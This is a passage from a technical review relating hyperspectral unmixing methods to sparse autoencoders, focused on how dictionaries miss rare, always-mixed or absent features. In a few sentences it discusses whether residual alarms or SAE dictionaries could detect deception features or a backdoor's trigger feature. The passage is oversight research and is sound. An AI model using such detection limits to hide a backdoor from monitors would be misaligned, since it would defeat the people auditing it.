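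This doesn't work with only two endmembers. The mixtures then lie on a line segment, and the smallest segment that contains them ends at the two outermost pixels. The 2014 paper proves that pure pixels are both necessary and sufficient in this case. The earlier toy dataset, with activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), has two features and no pure examples. After rescaling each activation to sum to one, the smallest enclosing segment ends at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which is the wrong dictionary again.

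In a simulation with mineral spectra in 224 bands, the 2014 team discarded all pixels above a chosen purity and ran MVES on 1,000 of the rest, repeating this 50 times. The error was zero when the chosen purity was above the threshold and positive otherwise. Nobody can check the condition this way on a real image, because γ depends on the unknown abundances. Computing γ is NP-hard in general, even when the abundances are known.

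In one special case that is easier to interpret, the image has, for every ordered pair of materials (i, j), a pixel that contains only those two and has more of i than of j. With four or more materials, this is enough for the smallest simplex to be the true one. With three, the larger share has to be above two thirds. For N materials, the condition requires N(N − 1) such pixels, which is 30 for six materials and almost 15 million for a dictionary of 3,840 atoms.

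The proof also assumes that no endmember is a combination of the others. A layer with 768 dimensions can't hold 3,840 such directions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a full SAE dictionary. It could still apply to a small group of features if a researcher could first separate that group from the rest.

### A triangle with its corners cut off

We can compare the methods directly on a small example. It has three endmembers at right angles, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the data contain every mixture in which no abundance exceeds 0.7. The data therefore fill the triangle of mixtures except for its three corners.

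Winter's criterion selects the largest triangle of pixels. Its corners are points such as (0.7, 0.3, 0), which is about 23 degrees from the true endmember. The best possible archetype, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), is about 17 degrees away. Archetypal analysis may not choose that point, because the triangle of pixels covers more of the data than the triangle of best archetypes (37% of the true triangle's area, compared with 30%).

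For the enclosing method, the main alternative to the true triangle is an inverted one whose sides run along the three cuts. In an equilateral triangle, the distances from any interior point to the three sides add up to the height. A mixture's distances from the sides of the true triangle are proportional to a₁, a₂ and a₃, which sum to 1. If c is the largest allowed abundance, its distances from the sides of the inverted triangle are proportional, on the same scale, to c − a₁, c − a₂ and c − a₃, which sum to 3c − 1. The inverted triangle is therefore 3c − 1 times as tall as the true one and has (3c − 1)² times its area.

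With a cap of 0.7, the inverted triangle has 1.21 times the area of the true one. Here γ is 0.73, which is above the threshold, and the minimum-volume method recovers all three endmembers exactly. With a cap of 0.6, the inverted triangle has 0.64 times the true area, and the method returns that triangle instead of the true one.

| Largest abundance | Winter's criterion | Best archetype | Smallest triangle |
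|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23° | 17° | 0° |
| 0.6 | 34° | 25° | 47° |

Neither theorem decides whether recovery succeeds at a cap of 0.6, because ρ (0.72) is above the threshold and γ (0.66) is below it. Every side of the true triangle has many pixels on it at this cap, so having N − 1 pixels on each face is not enough to guarantee recovery. The two triangles have equal areas at a cap of two thirds, which agrees with the bound for three materials in the special case above.

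As the data become more mixed, the anchored answers get gradually worse, while the minimum-volume answer stays perfect down to a cap of two thirds and then jumps to an error of almost 50 degrees. Its wrong corners are points like (−0.2, 0.6, 0.6), a blend of two materials with some of the third subtracted. In this example, requiring spectra to be nonnegative would exclude that point. That rule can't be used for a neural network, because activations and atoms can be negative.

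The 17-degree angle can be misleading for SAEs, because centring the data can make a missing direction recoverable. Subtracting the average mixture, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), turns the best archetype into about (0.37, −0.18, −0.18) and the true endmember into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which has exactly the same direction. But any three atoms that surround the origin in this plane can reconstruct the data perfectly, so training on reconstruction error does not favour the right ones.

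### A material with a constant companion

In the triangle example, each material appears with varying amounts of both others. Mortar between bricks is a harder case. Suppose a scene contains brick, mortar and grass. Some pixels are pure brick and some are pure grass. Every pixel has at least as much brick as mortar, and a few have equal amounts of the two.

The pixels now fill a triangle with corners at brick, grass and the even mixture of brick and mortar. This is also the smallest triangle that encloses them, so Craig's criterion returns the even mixture as the third endmember. Winter's criterion does the same, and so does archetypal analysis, with no reconstruction error.

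In this scene, the purity measure ρ is at its maximum of 1 because some pixels are pure. The other measure, γ, is at its minimum for three endmembers, 0.58, because no pixel has more mortar than brick. Adding more pixels of the same kind changes neither value. γ would rise only if the data included pixels with more mortar than brick, such as a mortar joint overgrown with grass.

A deception feature that fires only in fiction is like the mortar, because it always appears with the same companion. The objects in Fel and colleagues' collages were more like the materials in the triangle example, since each appeared with many different companions. These two kinds of mixing call for different remedies. Allowing atoms outside the hull may help when the companions vary, but when the companion is always the same, nothing in the data shows where the two features separate.

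### What noise does to an enclosing simplex

The theorems assume noiseless data. Noise is a serious problem because it spreads the data outwards, and a simplex that has to contain every pixel grows to cover the noisiest ones. The 2015 paper tested several minimum-volume methods on simulated images with six minerals and 10,000 pixels. In the most mixed images, no pixel had a purity above 0.8, while the threshold for six endmembers is 0.45.

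When the signal had 10,000 times the power of the noise, the average error was about 1.2 degrees for MVES, 1.0 for MVSA and 0.5 for SISAL. When it had only 100 times the power, the errors rose to 10.7, 11.1 and 4.0 degrees. HyperCSI, the method the paper introduces, had an error of 1.7 degrees at the higher noise level. It estimates each face of the simplex separately, then moves the faces inwards to undo some of the expansion.

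Activations are probably much noisier in this sense. The RA-SAE with 2,000 atoms reconstructed about 89% of the variance of DINOv2's activations, so the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 8 to 1 if the remainder counts as noise. The comparison is rough because part of the remainder must come from features that the dictionary lacks. Still, a method that has to enclose every activation would probably put its corners in the wrong places.

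### Archetypal unmixing on real scenes

Anchored methods avoid this problem because averaging cancels noise, and they can do much better than their first results suggest. *Entropic Descent Archetypal Analysis for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Zouaoui, Muhawenayo and colleagues, 2022) kept the constraint of archetypal analysis and changed the search for a solution. The usual algorithm alternates between fitting the abundances and fitting the weights that define the archetypes. Each step is a convex problem, with no false minima, but the joint problem is not convex, so the result depends on where the search starts and how it proceeds.

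Their method, EDAA, differs from the usual algorithm in three ways:

- It multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gradient, then rescales the weights to sum to one. They stay non-negative without any further correction.
- It starts with every archetype close to the average of the whole image.
- It runs 50 times with different random seeds and step sizes. Among the runs with an error within 5% of the best, it keeps the one whose two most similar endmembers are least alike.

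The last rule pushes the endmembers apart because archetypes can only err towards the inside of the simplex. An enclosing simplex could instead grow without limit, so Craig's criterion pulls the endmembers together.

Zouaoui and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets from five real images, using the Urban image twice, once with four materials and once with six. The table gives the average angle between estimated and reference endmembers. NMF-QMV is a matrix factorisation method with a penalty on volume.

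| Angle error in degrees | VCA | Plain archetypal analysis | EDAA | NMF-QMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samson (3 materials) | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Jasper Ridge (4) | 19.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 21.8 |
| Urban (4) | 26.7 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 22.4 |
| Urban (6) | 30.2 | 15.1 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| APEX (4) | 17.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 22.1 |
| Washington DC Mall (6) | 20.5 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 23.9 |

EDAA also had the lowest overall abundance error on all six. The difference is clearest in the Urban dataset with six materials, where Zouaoui and colleagues write that plain archetypal analysis completely missed Metal and Dirt. Its Metal endmember was 40.97 degrees from the reference, compared with 4.52 for EDAA. For Dirt, plain archetypal analysis came slightly closer to the reference spectrum than EDAA did (11.1 degrees against 13.3), but its abundance error was much larger (27.8% against 15.9%).

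Researchers picked these reference endmembers by hand from the images. This favours methods that build endmembers out of pixels, and may partly explain why NMF-QMV did so badly. The reference abundances come from a least-squares fit to the same spectra, so they aren't independent measurements either. The comparison therefore can't show how archetypal analysis handles a material without pure pixels.

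An average of pixels can always match a reference spectrum that was picked from the image. Plain archetypal analysis missed Metal because of its optimisation, not because it restricts endmembers to such averages, since EDAA found Metal under the same constraint.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new update rule. Zouaoui and colleagues consider the selection among runs key because it avoids solutions with nearly identical endmembers, and they needed at least 50 runs for very good results. They used plain archetypal analysis without this selection because it was too slow. On the six-material Urban dataset, it took 343 seconds, while all 50 runs of EDAA together took 75.

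Better optimisation didn't improve every endmember. In the Washington scene, EDAA's Roof endmember was 51 degrees from the reference, compared with 43 for plain archetypal analysis. Endnet, a neural network without the anchor constraint, came within 14 degrees. The Roof reference was also picked from the image, so the constraint doesn't explain EDAA's error here either.

Archetypal SAEs may have the same problem. Brzozowski and Chung didn't tune the settings, so the accuracy that their anchored dictionary lost on Pythia-160m may be partly due to poor training. To test this, a researcher could replace each atom of a good ordinary SAE with the closest permitted average, refit the codes and compute the loss. If this dictionary has a lower loss than the trained archetypal one, training failed to find a better solution that the anchor allows. A higher loss would be less informative, since some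 other permitted dictionary could still be better than the trained one.

### Simulated scenes with and without pure pixels

Simulated images don't need hand-picked references, because their true endmembers are known. Rasti and colleagues compared methods on three simulated images, at a noise level between the two described above. On the image with five materials and pure pixels for each, methods that pick pixels gave the best results. The table shows the angle errors on the other two, DC2 and DC3. DC2 has nine materials, pure pixels and spectra that vary from place to place, while DC3 has six materials and no pure pixels.

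| Angle error in degrees | DC2 (pure pixels) | DC3 (no pure pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| VCA, picks pixels | 0.53 | 4.70 |
| SiVM, picks pixels by volume | 0.45 | 7.09 |
| EDAA, averages pixels | 0.65 | 4.82 |
| SISAL, encloses pixels | 9.26 | 2.32 |
| NMF-QMV, penalises volume | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| MiSiCNet, neural network that penalises simplex size | 2.98 | 0.87 |

Without pure pixels, the three anchored methods were wrong by about 5 to 7 degrees. An error of this size could be enough to confuse one material with another, because spectra of different materials are often similar. In the library that supplied DC2's spectra, the closest pair is only 4.44 degrees apart.

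Over ten experiments, EDAA's error had a standard deviation of only 0.04 degrees on DC3, compared with 0.51 on DC2. Bad luck in the search would probably have produced more variation, so this miss looks like a limit of the anchor, unlike the miss of Metal in the Urban scene. The benchmark's four authors all helped develop EDAA, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Dropping the anchor did not guarantee a lower error. A Bayesian method, which infers endmembers and abundances from assumed probability distributions, had an error of 9.26 degrees on DC3, worse than any of the anchored methods. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues recommend such statistical methods for data so mixed that no pixels lie near the faces, but they evidently don't always work. The methods that did well on DC3 all favour a small simplex.

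That preference can also make the estimates worse. SISAL had the largest error of the six on DC2, perhaps because the varying spectra pushed pixels outside any simplex with fixed corners. NMF-QMV had the lowest error on DC3 but errors of 7 to 30 degrees on the real scenes. Zouaoui and colleagues attribute its poor results there to endmembers with negative values, which no real spectrum has. The hand-picked references probably raised its measured error too.

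An analyst who doesn't know whether an image has pure pixels could run both an anchored method and an enclosing method and compare the corners. If the enclosing method places a corner well outside the data, the cause may be an always-mixed material, noise or varying spectra, and telling which would take other evidence. If both methods return the same corner, the material may well be pure, but a material that always appears with the same other material, like the mortar, would give the same result.

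## What does unmixing do with materials that are rare or missing?

A rare material can be lost before the search for endmembers begins, even if it fills whole pixels. Many unmixing methods first compress the image from hundreds of bands to a few directions that hold nearly all of the signal. They usually find these directions with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which minimizes the total squared residual over all pixels for a chosen number of directions. Leaving out a single vehicle in an image of fields adds very little to that total, so the directions may not represent it at all.

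### Why an average overlooks one pixel

Kuybeda, Malah and Barzohar (2007), in *Rank Estimation and Redundancy Reduction of High-Dimensional Noisy Signals*, simulated an image with 100,000 pixels and 100 bands. The background spanned five dimensions, one rare pixel had a component outside them, and every pixel had noise of variance 1 in each band. They measured the rare pixel's strength as its squared length outside the background dimensions divided by the average squared length of the noise there. Even with the correct number of directions, six, the SVD represented the rare pixel poorly at ratios up to about 140. In the real images they examined, the ratio was at most 30.

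Along a typical direction, the squared noise summed over all pixels is about 100,000. By chance, the noisiest direction reaches about 106,000. A rare pixel with a ratio of 30 adds only about 2,850 along its own direction, for a total of roughly 103,000. This is less than the noisiest direction's total, so the SVD's sixth direction fits noise instead of the rare pixel.

Adding more background makes this worse, because the surplus of the noisiest direction grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the contribution of the single rare pixel stays the same. A larger dataset helps only if it also contains more of the rare material. If the material appears at a constant rate, its contribution grows in proportion to the number of pixels and eventually exceeds that surplus.

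### Bounding the worst residual

Kuybeda and colleagues replaced the total residual with the largest one. For a given number of directions k, they look for the subspace that solves

minimise (largest squared residual of any pixel)

The exact problem has one constraint for every pixel, which makes it impractical, so they use a greedy method called MX-SVD:

1. Start with the k leading directions from the SVD.
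2. Find the pixel with the largest residual and add that pixel itself to the basis.
3. Recompute the SVD on whatever lies at right angles to the selected pixels, using one direction fewer.
4. Repeat until the basis consists only of pixels, then go back to the combination of pixels and SVD directions that had the smallest worst residual.

The same three researchers later looked for the best subspace under this criterion without the greedy shortcut, in *Anomaly Preserving ℓ2,∞-Optimal Dimensionality Reduction Over a Grassmann Manifold* (2010).

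The full algorithm, MOCA, chooses k by raising it until the largest residual is probably noise. This works because the largest of many noise values is quite predictable. In the simulation, noise leaves an average squared residual of about 95 per pixel, and the largest among 100,000 pixels is about 166. A rare pixel with a ratio of 2 would have a squared residual of about 285, clearly above that maximum, although it adds only 190 to a total of about 9.5 million.

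Kuybeda and colleagues compared MOCA with minimum description length (MDL), a standard rule that weighs the fit against the number of parameters. On simulated data with five background dimensions and ten rare ones, MDL missed all ten when the ratio was low, while MOCA became reliable at a ratio of about 2. They also tried both methods on an image of farmland with some vehicles at the bottom. Both found seven dimensions in the part without vehicles. In the whole image, MDL still found seven but MOCA found ten, and four of MOCA's basis vectors were copies of pixels. They describe this image as typical of about 50 they processed, but report no totals for the others.

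MX-SVD's basis is partly data-anchored because it includes pixels copied from the data, so a data-anchored method can keep rare materials. An archetypal SAE loses them because k-means averages each rare point with thousands of ordinary ones. MX-SVD instead selects single points with large residuals, but it also copies their noise.

The method requires a known noise level and assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent between pixels. A faulty detector element would also produce a large residual, and the algorithm would keep that pixel just as it would keep one containing a vehicle. Keeping a pixel in the subspace only preserves the evidence for a later step and doesn't make the pixel an endmember.

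### A separate term for rare pixels

Another approach leaves the common subspace alone and gives unusual pixels a term of their own. RhyDe, a method for removing noise from hyperspectral images, uses the model

Y = EZ + S + N

where Y is the image with one pixel per column, E contains the few common directions, Z their weights and N the noise. S has a column for every pixel, but nearly all of its columns are zero. Zhuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperspectral Image Denoising and Anomaly Detection Based on Low-rank and Sparse Representations*, achieve this with a penalty on the sum of the column lengths. In effect, a pixel gets a non-zero column only if the common directions leave a remainder longer than a threshold.

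The threshold is a column length that pure noise exceeds about 1% of the time. In the main test only 0.02% of pixels were rare, so noise alone could put up to fifty times as many pixels over the threshold as there were rare ones. The detector therefore ranks pixels by the length of their column in S.

For that test, Zhuang and colleagues took two real scenes, replaced 0.02% of the pixels with the spectrum of a mineral, and added noise at four levels. They compared RhyDe with four other denoisers. One of these, GLF, had the best average image quality in all eight cases. On the noisiest version of the Pavia University scene, it averaged a signal-to-noise score of 49.8 decibels, compared with 49.3 for RhyDe. But all four competitors distorted the spectra of the planted minerals. In some of the cleaned images, a standard anomaly detector produced more false alarms than on the noisy originals.

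Similarly, on a real scene with pieces of coloured fabric as small as 0.25 square metres, the four other denoisers made the fabrics harder to detect, while RhyDe made them easier to detect. SAE researchers usually report average reconstruction error too, and a good average could hide similar damage to rare features.

RhyDe can also miss rare materials, because its detector only measures what lies outside the common subspace. Zhuang and colleagues found that detection became harder as the rare pixels' power outside that subspace fell relative to the noise. If a rare material's spectrum is a blend of common ones, it lies entirely within the subspace and the detector can't find it.

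### Discarding pixels without losing a material

Some accurate extraction methods are too slow to run on a full image, so it helps to discard most pixels first. Mizutani (2026), in *Hyperspectral Image Data Reduction for Endmember Extraction*, discards a pixel if some non-negative combination of the remaining ones reproduces it, which leaves the cone of the data unchanged. This cut the Urban image from 94,249 pixels to 483, and each of the six reference endmembers was close to at least one of them.

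The accompanying theorem assumes that every material has a pure pixel. It also scales each endmember so that its values sum to one. Let ε be the largest total of absolute noise in any pixel, and let ρ measure how far the endmembers are from being combinations of one another, from 0 (at least one is such a combination) up to 1. If ε < ρ/9, then every endmember w has its own surviving pixel a with

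total absolute difference between w and a < (9/ρ + 1)ε

This bound does not depend on how many pixels contain the material. One pure pixel out of a million is enough, which a guarantee about average error could not provide.

However, the bound is loose. With ρ = 0.5, the theorem holds for noise up to about 5.6%, but at that level the bound is about 1, half the largest possible difference between two such spectra. The noise must be around 0.5% for the bound to fall below 0.1.

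The complete method also begins with an SVD that keeps only as many directions as there are endmembers. This step could discard a rare material, and nothing in the theorem would recover it. The Urban dataset doesn't test this, because its reference materials are common, such as asphalt, grass and soil.

### When the library lacks a material

All of these methods need the material to be in the image. Library-based unmixing gets its endmembers from elsewhere. The US Geological Survey, for example, has published spectra of more than 1,300 materials. The fitting method is usually the sparse unmixing mentioned earlier, with the library as its dictionary. Fu, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Semiblind Hyperspectral Unmixing in the Presence of Spectral Library Mismatches*, give a common formulation:

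minimise ‖Y − DC‖² + λ × (sum of the lengths of the rows of C), with C ≥ 0

Here D is the library, and each row of C lists one material's abundances across the image. The penalty sets most rows to zero, which removes those materials from the solution.

This approach doesn't require pure pixels, so a material that always appears mixed can still have a correct endmember. But the penalty disadvantages rare materials. A material's row becomes non-zero only if the square root of the sum, over all pixels, of its squared match with the unexplained signal exceeds a threshold. A material in only one pixel must therefore match ten times as strongly there as a material in 100 pixels must match in each.

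Fitting each pixel separately avoids that disadvantage. In *Spectral World Renderer*, Lee, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) tested such a fit on simulated scenes where they knew every material, using a library of all the measured spectra in the scene. On an overlap scale from 0 to 1, the resulting maps scored 0.84 to 0.94 without noise and 0.32 to 0.77 with it. The fit also separated many rare materials that their learned dictionary had merged, so the pixels contained evidence of those materials that was lost in learning the dictionary.

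Fu and colleagues say the key assumption is that the library contains the spectrum of every material in the scene. As an example where this assumption fails, suppose there are three bands, and the library has road, (1, 0, 0), and grass, (0, 1, 0), but not paint, (0.6, 0, 0.8). A pixel that is half grass and half paint has the spectrum (0.3, 0.5, 0.4).

| | Road | Grass | Paint | Length of residual |
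|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Fit with non-negative abundances | 30% | 50% | – | 0.40 |
| Fit with abundances that also sum to one | 40% | 60% | – | 0.42 |

The fit assigns road to a pixel that contains none. If the paint had looked more like road, the fit would have assigned even more road and left a smaller residual. So the missing materials that distort the abundances most are also the hardest to notice.

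Most experiments have examined a milder problem, in which the library has an entry for every material but the entries are slightly wrong. Fu and colleagues simulated a scene with six materials from a library of 332 spectra, then added errors to the library, each at most a tenth as long as the shortest spectrum. MUSIC, a standard method for shortlisting library entries, had trouble telling two of the six from irrelevant entries. Their version, which lets each entry move a bounded distance before the comparison, clearly separated all six. Across a range of error sizes, their complete method had consistently lower abundance errors than standard sparse unmixing.

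The movable entries resemble the atoms of a relaxed archetypal SAE. When the library was nearly correct, the loosest bound on their movement made shortlisting slightly worse, because similar spectra became easier to confuse. The method still relies on every material having an entry close by, so it doesn't help with a material that is missing from the library altogether.

On a real image of Cuprite, Nevada, several library entries could add up to imitate an error in another entry. In *An Augmented Linear Mixing Model to Address Spectral Variability for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, Hong, Yokoya and colleagues (2018) fitted library entries to an observed spectrum that differed from its reference. The mineral axinite got most of the abundance, and the other entries together reproduced the difference. Their model avoids this by learning a second dictionary just for such variations, with a penalty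 that keeps it from resembling the endmembers.

### The residual as an alarm

When the dictionary can't reproduce a new material's spectrum, the residual reveals the mismatch. Lee and colleagues tested this on City, a simulated campus scene with 64 spectral bands and 11 material classes. They learned a dictionary of 11 endmembers from the original scene, then replaced the leaves of some trees with a mineral of nearly the same colour and similarly changed the finish of some cars. For each pixel, they measured the angle between the observed spectrum and its best non-negative fit.

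The angle clearly separated the substituted materials from the original ones, but not when the fit used only red, green and blue. In three dimensions, a few endmembers can reproduce almost any colour, so the mineral leaves had no residual. In 64 dimensions, 11 endmembers span at most 11 dimensions, so a new material can leave a residual in the other 53.

Lee and colleagues point out that the angle measures distance from the dictionary, not novelty. Dry leaves were harder to detect because their spectra are close to those of living vegetation, and familiar materials that the dictionary represents badly also scored high. Another favourable condition in the test was that the dictionary came from a scene known to contain none of the substitutes. If the substitutes had been present during training, the dictionary could have learned them, which would have removed the residual.

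Mixing makes the residual an even weaker sign of a missing material. A material that makes up a share a of a pixel, at an angle θ to everything the dictionary can produce, leaves a residual of about a × sin θ. The closest pair in the library mentioned earlier is 4.44 degrees apart. At that angle and a share of one half, the residual is 0.15% of the pixel's squared length, while noise at a typical level leaves about 1%.

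A small residual doesn't show that the materials are right, either. In another simulated scene, a market, a pipeline using VCA reproduced the spectra slightly better than Lee and colleagues' method, with average errors of 1.85 and 1.95 degrees. But its endmembers were off by 26.9 degrees on average, compared with 2.4, and its maps scored 0.24 for overlap, compared with 0.78. Part of that gap came from dictionary size, because VCA had 6 endmembers and the other method had 24. When both had 24, the overlap scores were 0.32 and 0.78.

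### How far the comparison with SAEs goes

The alarm worked in City because the scene had far more bands than endmembers. SAEs have more atoms than dimensions. A dictionary of 3,840 atoms in a 768-dimensional layer will normally span the whole space, which would leave no signal outside the common subspace for RhyDe's test to measure.

The simplest example is the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose a dictionary contains all three, and a new feature points exactly opposite to the first. The second and third directions add up to the new one, so the SAE reconstructs it with a code of 1 on each and zero residual. A researcher would conclude that two familiar features had fired.

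Library spectra can also outnumber the bands, but spectra have no negative values, so their non-negative combinations can't reach every direction. Atoms can have negative values, and if 3,840 of them pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, their non-negative combinations would almost certainly cover the entire space.

An SAE can use only a few atoms at a time, however, so a missing feature still leaves some reconstruction error that can reveal it. If the new feature's direction is also random, the best single atom reconstructs less than 2% of its squared length. By a rough calculation, the best 32 atoms reconstruct between a quarter and a half, and the best 256 well over half. Real features aren't random, and one that resembles known features would leave less error. How much of a new feature an SAE absorbs therefore depends heavily on how many atoms it may use, and a very sparse code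 would detect missing features better than a dense one.

Even then, the new residual has to stand out from the usual one. The RA-SAE with 2,000 atoms failed to reconstruct about 11% of the variance in ordinary DINOv2 activations. If a new feature supplies a tenth of an activation's squared length and the atoms absorb a third of that, the residual grows by about 7 percentage points, which may be within the normal variation between activations. A worst-residual rule like MOCA's would have the same difficulty, since it needs a dictionary that fits everything else down to predictable noise.

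Mizutani's guarantee doesn't transfer well to activations either. After centring, the cone they generate can be the whole space. In that case, the reduction step keeps at most two points per dimension, or 1,536 in a 768-dimensional layer. That is too few to include a separate example for each of 3,840 features, and which points it keeps could depend on the order in which the algorithm checks them.

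A missing endmember is also harder to notice when abundances don't have to sum to one. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenes, white marble is four times as bright as grey masonry, but their spectra are only 3.8 degrees apart in direction. If abundances must sum to one, a masonry endmember can't reproduce the marble's brightness, so the marble leaves a large residual. Without that constraint, one endmember can reconstruct both spectra accurately. SAE codes don't have to sum to one either, so two features with nearly the same direction can share an atom without much error.

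A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help with rare materials. Lee and colleagues note that frequent materials tend to absorb the extra endmembers. To counter this, they grouped pixels by appearance and started one endmember from each group. At a fixed dictionary size, this improved the maps in six of eight scenes and worsened them in the other two.

Libraries would be the most useful part of unmixing to borrow, because they include materials that the image doesn't. But their entries come from samples measured in a laboratory, and nobody has an equivalent collection of a model's features.

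Absence also means different things in the two fields. A remote sensing analyst wants to describe a particular image, so if it shows no water, a dictionary without water is complete. An interpretability dataset is only a sample of the inputs a model might receive, so a feature absent from it could still activate on later inputs. City is the closer parallel, because there the dictionary came from one scene and the new materials appeared in another, where they showed up in the residual only once they were in view. Similarly, a residual alarm on a language model could at best flag a backdoor's trigger feature when someone uses the trigger, not before.

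## Which rare or always-mixed features do sparse autoencoders fail to learn?

Researchers have also directly measured what SAEs miss, mostly by planting known features in synthetic activations and checking which ones a dictionary recovers. An SAE may miss a rare feature either because the feature never fired in the training data or because it fired but the SAE didn't learn a dictionary atom for it.

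### How many tokens it takes for a rare feature to fire

If a feature fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it never fires in n tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens will fire about 25 times in 250 million tokens, with a negligible chance of never firing. In 5 million tokens, that chance rises to 61%.

The formula also shows that a feature with no firings in a sample may still fire rarely. If a researcher can recognise a feature and finds no firings in 250 million tokens, setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence the firing rate p is below about 1.2 per 100 million tokens.

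This bound is too optimistic because tokens from the same document or image are not independent. DINOv2's 250 million activations come from only about 1.28 million images. If a feature depends on what is in the image, the effective sample size is the number of images. We could then conclude from no firings only that the feature occurs in fewer than about 2.3 images per million.

Average performance is a poor indicator that a dataset is too small. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens matched much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million, both in reconstruction and in several functional tests. But training runs reliably learned the same features only with more data.

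### Why firing is not enough

A dictionary has a limited number of atoms, so features compete for them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as an allocation problem. If feature i fires with probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ of the N atoms, the SAE should choose the allocation that minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

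where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it fires. If every feature is a single direction of equal strength, the best choice is one atom for each of the N most common features and none for the rest. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, makes the same assumption about SAEs with 4,096 atoms trained on 16,384 planted features.

A feature's strength also affects whether it is learned, as the earlier bound of p × s on the average loss suggests. Feature i appears with frequency pᵢ and adds a vector of squared length sᵢ. If the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active atom, an atom for this feature lowers the average loss by pᵢ(sᵢ − λ). When λ is small, the ranking of features depends mainly on frequency times squared strength.

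Learning a rare feature can reduce reconstruction error more than learning a common one if the rare feature is strong enough. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) planted rare features that fire on 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1, and common features that fire on 20% with a typical strength of 0.2. Frequency times squared strength is 0.02 for the rare features and 0.008 for the common ones, so an atom for a rare feature removes 2.5 times as much error.

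Michaud and colleagues note that learning features in order of frequency agrees with an earlier result from the AI company Anthropic. In 2024, its researchers trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They checked whether the dictionaries had features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached a threshold slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live atoms (atoms that ever fire).

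The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live atoms, so its threshold is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. The hypothetical feature for nerve agent synthesis, which fires on one token in 10 million, would have about an even chance of getting an atom in that dictionary. It would probably have none in a dictionary with a million live atoms.

If the same rule applied to the DINOv2 dictionaries with 3,840 atoms, a feature would need to fire about 65,000 times in 250 million tokens to have an even chance of being learned. This is a large extrapolation in dictionary size and from text to images, but it suggests that a small dictionary, anchored or not, will miss many features that fire thousands of times.

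The Anthropic researchers counted how often a concept's name appeared in text similar to the model's own training data, so rare concepts may have lacked features partly because the model had learned them less well. But some of the missing features clearly did exist, since the model could list every London borough while the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

The dictionary may also represent a concept without a dedicated atom. For example, one atom for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A researcher who looks through the atoms one by one would not find one for New York City.

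A larger dictionary doesn't always help an SAE learn rare features, because common ones may take up the extra atoms. This can happen when the common features are not single directions, like the circles of days and months mentioned earlier. Michaud and colleagues found that a simple SAE can keep lowering its loss on a circle by covering it with more atoms, each active on a shorter arc. In a simulation where the loss on one common feature kept falling slowly in this way, a dictionary of 100 million atoms represented only 3 million features.

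The paper does not establish whether real SAEs behave like this. In its experiments with shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling early and extra atoms helped little. Its model also assumes that different features occupy directions at right angles, which isn't true in superposition.

### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery on synthetic activations with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 atoms and set it to use 20 at a time, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

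The comparison included four kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on nonzero codes to a whole batch, so the number of nonzero codes can vary between activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself.

| True features recovered | All features equally common | Frequencies vary widely |
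|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the second setting, feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 316,000 to one in 16. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, so variance explained doesn't distinguish a dictionary with 43% of the features from one with 8%.

Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. If SAEs recovered features strictly in order of frequency, a 43% recovery rate would include features that fire as rarely as once in about 1,100 activations, while an 8% rate would include only those that fire at least once in about 35.

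Rare features have little effect on the average error. With these frequencies, the least common 57% of features produce about 1.4% of all firings, so a dictionary could leave out more than half of the true features and lose only a percent or two of the variance.

But rarity doesn't explain everything, because three of the four SAEs also failed when all features were equally common. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, also found that TopK does well when the dictionary is the right size. Agreement between separate TopK runs was about 0.97 out of 1 on synthetic data and about 0.80 on language model activations, and it depended on how often a feature fired.

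The test was also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each feature's closest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.33. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average similarity to the closest neighbour of about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the language model Gemma 2 2B would be similarly crowded to their benchmark if it had a billion features.

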